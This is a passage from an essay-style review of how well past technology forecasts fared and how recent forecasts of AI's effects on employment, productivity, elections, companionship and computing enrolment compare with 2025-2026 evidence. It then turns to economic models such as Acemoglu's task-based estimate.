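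Simon had generalised from logic and chess, where the rules are explicit and a program can search through the options. People can recognise a cup or cross a cluttered room without effort, but these tasks proved much harder to program. Simon had made a similar mistake in 1957, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion, but it took forty years, until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. A company that had planned around the predicted date would have wasted a lot of money.

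Alongside his technical forecast, Simon made an economic one that people rarely quote but that did much better. He expected machines to change which jobs people did without causing mass unemployment. He argued that even if machines could do everything, employers would use them where their advantage over people was greatest. For example, if a machine can process 100 invoices or give two haircuts in an hour, and a person can process ten invoices or give one haircut, the machine is better at both. But a haircut takes the machine as long as 50 invoices and takes the person only as long as ten, so it makes sense to leave the haircuts to the person. Simon thought that people would keep this kind of relative advantage in rough physical work, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services where customers want to deal with a human being.

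American employment grew by about 40 million between 1960 and 1985, and factory workers became a smaller share of the total, as he had expected. But it is hard to know how much credit he deserves, because his claim was about an economy in which machines could do any job. Machines couldn't do that in those years, so the claim went untested.

### Why the uses of an invention are hard to foresee

Keynes misjudged what people would want, and Simon misjudged how fast the technology would improve. Even when an invention already works, people often can't tell what it will be good for. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg gives the example of the laser, which patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent because light had never mattered to communications. Guglielmo Marconi expected ships, navies and newspapers to use radio for private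 messages, and did not think of broadcasting.

Some forecasters underestimated new inventions partly because inventions tend to arrive in a crude state, and people naturally see them as supplements to something familiar. The first electronic computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room. Anyone who thought the world needed only a few machines like that was probably right, but it was a mistake to assume that computers would stay like that. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it believed one would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

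An invention may also need other inventions before it matters much. The laser was no use to telephone companies until engineers had developed glass fibres that could carry its light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. To predict in 1960 how lasers would affect the price of a phone call, a forecaster would have had to foresee the fibres as well. Some inventions also need new ways of organising work, which is partly why factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

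Competition from both older and newer technologies adds to the uncertainty. Shipbuilders greatly improved wooden sailing ships between 1850 and 1880, as steamships were coming in, and labour-saving machinery cut the crew a sailing ship needed by two-thirds. Communications satellites had excellent prospects until fibre-optic cables undercut them in the 1980s. An invention that works perfectly may also cost too much, as the supersonic airliner Concorde did.

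Rosenberg admits that this evidence is anecdotal, although he deliberately chose some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century. In a published reply, the economic historian Joel Mokyr remarks that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions. Such a collection can explain why forecasts go wrong but not how often. Mokyr adds that people who expect to lose from an invention may resist it, so forecasting its effects partly involves forecasting politics. Rosenberg leaves out this source of uncertainty.

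### When social forecasts succeeded

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool looked for good forecasts as well as bad ones. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compares what people expected of the telephone, from 1876 until the Second World War, with what happened. Two years after patenting the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network in which wires ran from homes, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them, with further lines joining the offices of different cities. This took considerable foresight, because early customers mostly rented telephones in pairs, with a private wire between them. Rosenberg, by contrast, treats Bell as shortsighted because his patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy".

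Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis. They asked who would pay for a telephone and what those customers would pay for. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less need of telephones than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. He was right to compare the telephone with the alternative, but he didn't allow for how good and cheap the telephone would become. Bell and the managers who followed him had an advantage over most forecasters because they could build the system they predicted.

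The telephone's wider effects were harder to predict because it often pushed society in opposite directions. It let companies move their offices from factories to city-centre skyscrapers, but it also made it easier for families and businesses to leave for the suburbs. Even the direction of such effects is difficult to forecast, since a prediction that telephones would concentrate cities and a prediction that they would spread them out would both have been partly right.

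### Is the record better than it looks?

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives a more favourable account. He hired a research group, Arb, to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. When ambiguous cases and near misses are left out, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Most of the predictions were about events at least thirty years ahead. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground.

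Karnofsky thinks this is respectable for casual guesses, many of which were far from obvious. His figures can also be used to check Wise's finding, because Arb separated predictions about technology alone from those about its interaction with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives the following counts.

| Writer | Right about technology | Right about economy or culture |
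|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself, as did the forecasters Wise studied from decades earlier. There are few predictions from Asimov and Heinlein, but finding the same pattern in two quite different groups makes it somewhat more credible.

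The overall percentages are much less secure, because they depend heavily on how the predictions are graded. Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists, objects to counting near misses as correct. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposes, lowers Asimov's score to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Luu also found that Arb had marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which could hardly have been wrong. Under Luu's own strict grading, the best of the well-known futurists scored 10 percent. Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent on a list of predictions for which an associate of Kurzweil's had given him 86 percent.

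Vague wording makes such disputes hard to avoid. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That forecast could be true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in the world in 2000 is easy to check, and was only about 4 percent too high.

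Muehlhauser also points out that past forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and that nobody asked a comparison group the same questions at the time. Without that comparison, a score of 45 percent could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the questions were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political experts avoids most of these problems, but his 2005 book on it covered few forecasts of ten years or more.

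Researchers also tend to study people who are still famous, some of them because they were right. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80 percent of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right, but Wells might not have attracted a study if he had got everything wrong. One reader made the same objection to Karnofsky's choice of writers, arguing that science fiction with a badly dated future is less likely to become a classic. Luu's favourable examples have this problem too. Luu found, contrary to Wise, that people with deep knowledge of their field forecast it well, but had picked these people from memory because their records seemed good.

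It makes little sense to compare accuracy percentages from different studies, because each study has its own questions and standards. Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy because the same judges graded both sets of forecasts. These comparisons suggest that forecasters predict technology better than its effects, and that they do better in fields where costs are steadily falling.

### From past technologies to AI

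AI seems to resemble computing when Kahn and Wiener wrote, in that its costs have fallen steadily for years, which is a reason to take forecasts of its capabilities fairly seriously. Forecasts of its effects on jobs or family life are the kind that has had the worse record, even when the same people make them. An AI company's correct predictions about its next model are therefore not much reason to trust its predictions about unemployment. Keynes's example suggests that an economist could correctly predict that AI will double incomes and still be wrong about whether people will work less.

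Critics often cite Simon's failed forecast when someone predicts that machines will soon be able to do any job. The failure is a good reason to doubt the predicted date, especially if the prediction extrapolates from tasks with clear rules. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if such machines did arrive, because no earlier technology could do most of the work that people do. Workers who lost jobs to past machines could usually move to work that machines did badly. If AI left little work of that kind, there would be no earlier case to compare it with.

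The delays that Rosenberg describes may also be a poor guide to AI. People had to discover uses for lasers and computers, and then invent whatever else was needed. AI systems can already help with both, which could shorten the delays, though it is hard to say by how much. Somebody would still have to pay for the new equipment and reorganise the work.

Karnofsky expects today's forecasts about AI to be better than those of the science-fiction writers, because researchers now spend thousands of hours on them, state probabilities and practise calibration. John Wentworth, an AI researcher who commented on the post, guessed that they would be somewhat worse, because people who write such reports try to look respectable as well as be accurate. The historical record can't settle this, since so few of the old forecasts came with probabilities. Forecasts made about AI since 2013 are a more direct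 test, and some of them can now be checked against what happened.

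## Have recent forecasts of AI's effects come true so far?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were measuring exposure, meaning what computers could do, and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Many people who quoted the figure took it as a forecast of mass unemployment, but the United States now has over 20 million more jobs than it had in 2013.

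### How researchers measure exposure

Frey and Osborne reached their figure in five steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 of the occupations by hand and marked each one as automatable or not.
3. They chose nine O*NET ratings for things they thought machines did badly, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
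4. A statistical program learned from the 70 marked occupations how those ratings went with the marks, and then gave all 702 a probability of being automatable.
5. They added up the jobs in every occupation with a probability above 70 percent.

The result depends heavily on treating an occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a study for the OECD, used individual workers' reports of their tasks and estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. Many people in occupations classed as automatable spent part of their time on work that machines did badly, such as dealing with customers face to face.

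The method also depends on the experts' idea of what machines will be good at. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 96 percent probability of automation and developers of application software 4 percent. American restaurants employed about 1 million cooks in 2013 and about 1.4 million ten years later, while software developers are now near the top of most lists of jobs exposed to AI. The method can't correct such mistakes, because the program learns from the experts' labels and applies their errors to every similar occupation.

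Most recent studies use a newer measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which scores each task in a job. A task counts fully if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, and counts half if that would require extra software built around the chatbot. If a job has ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot could speed up three by itself and four more with extra software, the job's exposure is 30 percent plus half of 40 percent, or 50 percent. Researchers rank occupations by this score and compare how employment has changed in the most and least exposed ones. Other researchers start from data on actual use, such as Anthropic's figures on which tasks people bring to its chatbot Claude and whether they hand those tasks over or work on them with Claude.

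### The test of Blinder's list

Nobody can yet say how well these scores predict job losses over a decade, but we can check an older list of the same type. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder asked which American jobs could move abroad now that so much work could be delivered over the internet. For each of 817 occupations, he asked whether the worker had to be in a particular place, as a childminder does, and if not, how easily someone in another country could do the work. He concluded that employers could offshore 22 to 29 percent of US jobs within a decade or two. Like Frey and Osborne, he stressed that he was measuring what was possible.

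In *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), Adam Ozimek, an economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, checked Blinder's list. He could track 26 of the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. Over about ten years, 15 of them gained jobs and 11 lost jobs, for a combined net loss of fewer than 200,000. Occupations in Blinder's next most offshorable category gained more than 1.5 million jobs. The number of data-entry clerks fell, as one would expect from the list, but the number of actuaries rose.

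Blinder's list was a fair guide to which jobs would change, though a bad one to which would disappear. Ozimek found that people in the listed jobs had become more likely to work from home. The work could be done at a distance, but employers mostly responded by letting Americans do it from home.

AI exposure may not turn out to be as harmless as exposure to offshoring. Foreign workers become more expensive as more companies compete to hire them, which limits how much work moves abroad. The price of a given AI capability has been falling, and software isn't scarce in the same way. The offshoring test is good evidence that exposure alone is a poor predictor of employment, but it doesn't show how large AI's effect will be.

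### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten years, a period that has just ended.

Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. By then American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But most of these products look for only one or a few conditions, and many perform worse on images from hospitals whose data wasn't used to develop them. Mousa also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their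 time interpreting images, and the rest on other work such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. Faster reading can increase the demand for radiologists, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and believed he had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a reasonable defence of the technical forecast, but in 2016 he had also said that people should stop training radiologists. The training takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice, they would have been short of thousands of radiologists by 2025.

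### Amodei's deadline

In May 2025, Amodei made a much broader forecast, telling the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it has begun but is far from over. Since he said "could" and gave no probability, the forecast would be hard to score even in 2030.

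If he meant the early end of the period, he was wrong. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) describes a US economy that was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, which usually means an unemployment rate of a little over 4 percent. About ten million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach 10 percent. That could still happen by 2030, since the rate rose from 4.4 percent to 10 percent between the spring of 2007 and October 2009, but that rise took a financial crisis.

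The claim about entry-level jobs is better supported. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, about 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap.

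The 13 percent figure often given in news reports comes from the first version of the study, in August 2025, which adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The simpler measure would have given 15 percent on the same data, so on that measure the gap has widened by about four points in eleven months. It has grown by a little over a third of a point a month, compared with an average of nearly half a point a month before that, so there is no sign that the growth is speeding up.

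This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as an assistant. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, and interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

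### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The most exposed jobs are mostly jobs for graduates, so something else that hurt graduates might look like an effect of AI. Before any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

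It isn't clear whether to adjust for education. Chatbots are good at the written, teachable knowledge that people acquire at college, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

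Higher interest rates are another possible cause of the fall in employment among beginners in exposed jobs. The Federal Reserve raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, just before and after ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing tends to make companies cautious about hiring. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes this argument, and reports that businesses talking to the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly described AI's effect on employment as limited so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that higher rates reduce employment in general but don't explain well why employment fell so much more for beginners in exposed jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which makes the interest-rate explanation less plausible than it was in 2024.

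The most serious challenge comes from a Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which identifies workers who used AI, whereas exposure measures show only which jobs it could affect. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including software development, journalism and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in these outcomes for users and non-users after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 percent in either direction.

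They also found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, much as in the United States. But it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were directly replacing young workers, their employment should have fallen more where employers encouraged its use.

AI could still be responsible in ways that comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss. A translation agency that uses no AI may stop hiring because its customers now use a chatbot, or because it has lost business to a rival that uses one. Employers may also delay hiring because they expect to need fewer people later. The Danish data end in December 2024, when most people used AI to answer questions and draft text, and before agents could do a day's programming by themselves. The study is therefore strong evidence about chatbots in their first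 two years, but much weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026.

A forecast that AI would change how office work is done would have been right in Denmark by 2024, even though pay and hours had not moved. Much of this activity does not appear in the usual statistics. Where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, trained them and provided their own chatbot, 93 percent of workers had used one for work, and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other parts of the job, and some also took on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written.

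### Pay, job searches and new graduates

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis finds that employment in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI has fallen by 1 percent since late 2022, while overall employment has grown by about 2.5 percent. Weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. If AI were only making workers in these industries less valuable, their pay should be falling too.

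Davis thinks AI replaces what beginners know and makes what experienced workers know more valuable. A chatbot can quickly look up precedents, as a new lawyer would, while an experienced lawyer knows which argument a particular judge will accept. To test this, he compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in each of 205 occupations. Greater exposure to AI was associated with slower wage growth in occupations where experience adds little to pay, and with slightly faster growth where it adds a lot. The effects are small, a few tenths of a percentage point, but they fit the age pattern in the ADP data.

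Other researchers agree that layoffs aren't the main problem, but they disagree about who is having trouble finding work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because unemployed people there take longer to find a job. A Dallas Fed analysis attributes the fall in young people's employment mostly to fewer of them moving straight into work from outside the labour force, such as from college. The job market has also become harder for people in jobs less exposed to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate that these workers account for about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which Americans find work.

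Studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them go into low-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

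Both could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover recent graduates as a whole, so a bad year for computer science graduates might not show up in them. They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or its scope for remote work, and report some evidence of a link with remote work. But a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, and so doesn't raise the unemployment rate. Anyone who forecast a wave of unemployed graduates for 2026 was wrong, but a forecast that some graduates would have to settle for worse jobs looks fairly accurate.

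Evidence from job adverts is also mixed. Dallas Fed research found that Texas companies that had relied more on occupations exposed to AI before ChatGPT were posting 8 to 9 percent fewer jobs by early 2026. New York Fed economists found little link between overall exposure and falling adverts (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, which regularly checks American employment data for signs of AI's effects, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). According to a review for Brookings, a Washington research institute, the evidence is inconclusive and it is too early to say that AI has harmed any particular group of workers.

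That may be too cautious about young people in exposed jobs, since many data sets now show some kind of decline, but it is a fair judgement of whether AI caused the decline.

Many people expected AI to empty call centres. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that tracks workforces, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that the industry employs 5.3 percent fewer people worldwide than at its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who left call centres found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. Yet in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, the industry association counted about 60,000 more jobs in call centres and related businesses in 2025. The forecast seems right about the direction of employment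 worldwide, but the decline has so far been modest.

### GDP and productivity

So far AI has raised American GDP mainly through a boom in data-centre building and share prices, not by making workers more productive. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the building boom.

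This is surprisingly little for one of the largest investment booms in peacetime American history. Spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But the United States imports most of the computers, and GDP counts only domestic production. Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went abroad, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP. Shares in AI companies have also risen, and people who feel richer spend more. Including that effect brings the total to about 0.6 percent. As Furman says, this is the result of one model, and much of the gain could vanish if share prices fell.

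Productivity matters more for the long-run forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1 percent in a year, which is respectable by recent standards but at the low end of the range for the past two years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, attributes the recent pickup mostly to events before generative AI spread. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Forecasts of a clear jump in national productivity by 2026 were wrong.

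### Why small totals don't settle much

One would see a muted effect on the whole economy if AI were never going to matter much, but one would also see roughly the same thing early in a very large change, for several reasons.

The simplest explanation is that the people affected so far are a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1 percent of all jobs, spread over three and a half years. Total employment often changes by that much in a single year for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports from the same payroll data that employment in the most exposed occupations, across all ages, fell by just 0.2 percent in the year to April 2026. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic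 policy research, warns that AI may be disrupting small parts of the economy without the effects being visible in national figures.

Two very different futures can also look alike for years. Suppose that in one of them AI eliminates 0.1 percent of jobs in the first year, and the number doubles every year after that. In the other, it eliminates a steady 0.375 percent a year. (All of these figures are invented.)

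| Years since the start | Jobs lost if the pace doubles | Jobs lost at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 12.7% | 2.6% |

After four years, total job losses are the same in both economies, and for the first three years the one heading for disaster looks healthier. The pace of losses is more informative than the total, since by the fourth year the economy heading for disaster is losing jobs twice as fast as the other. It therefore matters that the gap for young American workers has been widening steadily, not accelerating. But a year is a short time to detect a change of pace, and the most capable agents are newer than most of the data.

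Productivity figures can also mislead because the gains from a new technology can take time to appear. Humlum and Vestergaard recall the economist Robert Solow's complaint in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Those statistics improved from about 1995. When a company takes up a new technology, its staff spend months learning to use it and redesigning their work. Statisticians record the hours but not the know-how the company is building up, so measured productivity can stagnate or even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Only about a quarter of US businesses were using AI in late 2026, so many had yet to begin this adjustment.

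The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse any forecast that hasn't come true, because a technology that will never raise productivity much looks just like one that is still at the bottom of the curve. How much the lack of change in national figures should alter someone's view depends on what they expected to see by now. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought a large effect and a small effect equally likely. They also thought the chance that national figures would still show little change in 2026 was 80 percent if the effect was going to be large, and 95 percent if it was going to be small. After seeing little change, they should lower the chance of a large effect from 50 percent to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. Someone who had been sure that a large effect would be obvious by now should lower it much further.

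### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

Forecasts about social life rarely include numbers, but the warnings about AI and elections did specify a time period. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, when some three billion people were due to vote, and gave AI as one of the reasons. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

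AI disinformation did not appear in elections on the scale that people had warned about. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely during Britain's general election, and 11 during the European and French elections. After the American election, they found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result, though they noted that the data for judging this were poor. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in that conclusion, but independent researchers reached similar conclusions.

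In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the 78 uses of AI they examined were not meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to address voters in other languages. Most of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI, using a misleading caption or ordinary editing software.

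Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted this in a 2023 article. They argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown because there was already far more false material than anyone wanted to read, so making it easier to produce would have little effect. Like the best telephone forecasters Pool studied, they asked who would want the product.

Their argument applies to fake pictures and articles, and may not apply to conversation. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans discuss the 2024 candidates with a chatbot that favoured one of them. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for television-style political adverts. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The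 participants were volunteers in an experiment, and a campaign would have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot. But AI was evidently able to persuade people by then, and campaigns had barely begun to use it that way, so the failure of the warnings about 2024 is not much reassurance about 2028.

### Companions

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries found that 33 percent of those aged 15 to 22 had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in November 2026. Young people who treated AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. About 93 percent of all those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI doesn't seem to have replaced human friends for most of them.

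Economists' forecasts contain almost nothing about emotional attachment to AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues, for example, covered growth, work and wealth. The people who predicted this attachment were mostly observing how users behaved. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, was shocked at how quickly people confided in it. In *Alone Together* (2011), the psychologist Sherry Turkle described children and old people growing attached to toy robots, and warned that many would come to accept simulated company. She was right about the attachment, but she wrote mostly about robots that people could hold, and the companions that became popular are text and voices on a phone.

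The forecast with the most accurate date came from Kurzweil, whose general record Luu rated poorly. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers and even lovers. Companion apps such as Replika already had millions of users by 2019. But a handful of enthusiasts would have been enough to make "starting to" true. Nobody seems to have predicted that about a third of young people would be using AI this way by 2026.

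### Fewer computer science students

Enrolment in computing has fallen, contrary to most official expectations. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still projected that employment of software developers and testers would grow by 25 percent between 2022 and 2032. Students had been acting on such forecasts for years, and computing was among the fastest-growing subjects. In the autumn of 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in Business Standard. Over two years, the subject has lost 18 percent of its undergraduates and 27 percent of its graduate students.

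Press reports mostly attribute the fall to AI and the shortage of entry-level programming jobs. Other causes probably contributed. For example, many graduate students in American computing departments come from abroad, so tighter visa rules may explain part of the larger fall there.

A few people did say that fewer students should learn to program. In February 2024, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told an audience in Dubai that children no longer needed to. But students choosing a subject in 2026 had heard two years of such remarks, as well as Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. If those forecasts put students off, they helped cause the decline, as in Merton's story of the bank.

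This will make the employment figures harder to interpret. The students who chose not to study computing in 2026 would have started looking for work around 2030, the year of Amodei's deadline. Fewer 22-year-olds will then have computing degrees, so the number of young programmers will drop even if AI replaces none of them.

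## How do economic models turn assumptions about AI into forecasts?

The employment and productivity figures of 2026 are consistent with very different futures, so forecasts for 2030 or 2035 need another basis. Economists usually assume how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it, then calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs. Some models give a gain too small to notice, and others give growth that speeds up without limit within six years. All these forecasts are conditional on their assumptions, which account for most of the disagreement.

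### Adding up the savings

The simplest model treats AI as a cheaper way of doing tasks that people already do. If a hotel spends 5 percent of its budget on answering emails, and AI makes that work 20 percent cheaper, the hotel saves 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent of its budget. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the same reasoning to the whole American economy:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

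The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 why such a simple multiplication can work. In an efficient economy, the effect of a small saving on total productivity depends only on how much people spend on the task. This approximation becomes less accurate as the savings get larger.

Acemoglu's calculation has four steps:

1. Exposure scores of the kind described earlier suggest that AI could affect about 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
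2. He assumes that using AI will be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, a share he takes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. In experiments with professional writers and customer-support staff, AI saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs. Wages make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent.
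4. The gain in TFP is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent after ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Deciding what to do about a patient's persistent cough is harder. Allowing for harder tasks like this one lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

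If using AI became profitable for all the exposed tasks, the TFP gain would be 0.199 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over ten years. That is more than four times the original estimate, but still only 0.29 points a year. If transformative AI means AI that triples TFP growth, then in an economy whose TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, it would have to add 2 points a year, or about 22 percent over a decade. Cost savings of 14.4 percent would not be enough even if AI affected every task in the economy. Anyone who expects transformative AI must therefore expect much larger savings per task, or some effect that the formula leaves out.

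Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same formula with more generous inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. With these inputs, it projects that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, the figure mentioned at the start.

Acemoglu's inputs are more out of date than his formula, because the experiments behind them tested early chatbots, not today's agents. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* stresses a problem with the formula itself, which leaves out what may be AI's most important effects, such as faster research. If more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power, that alone might double productivity growth. Acemoglu doesn't expect changes on that scale soon. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech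 expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he still thought widespread automation would not come within the next few years.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

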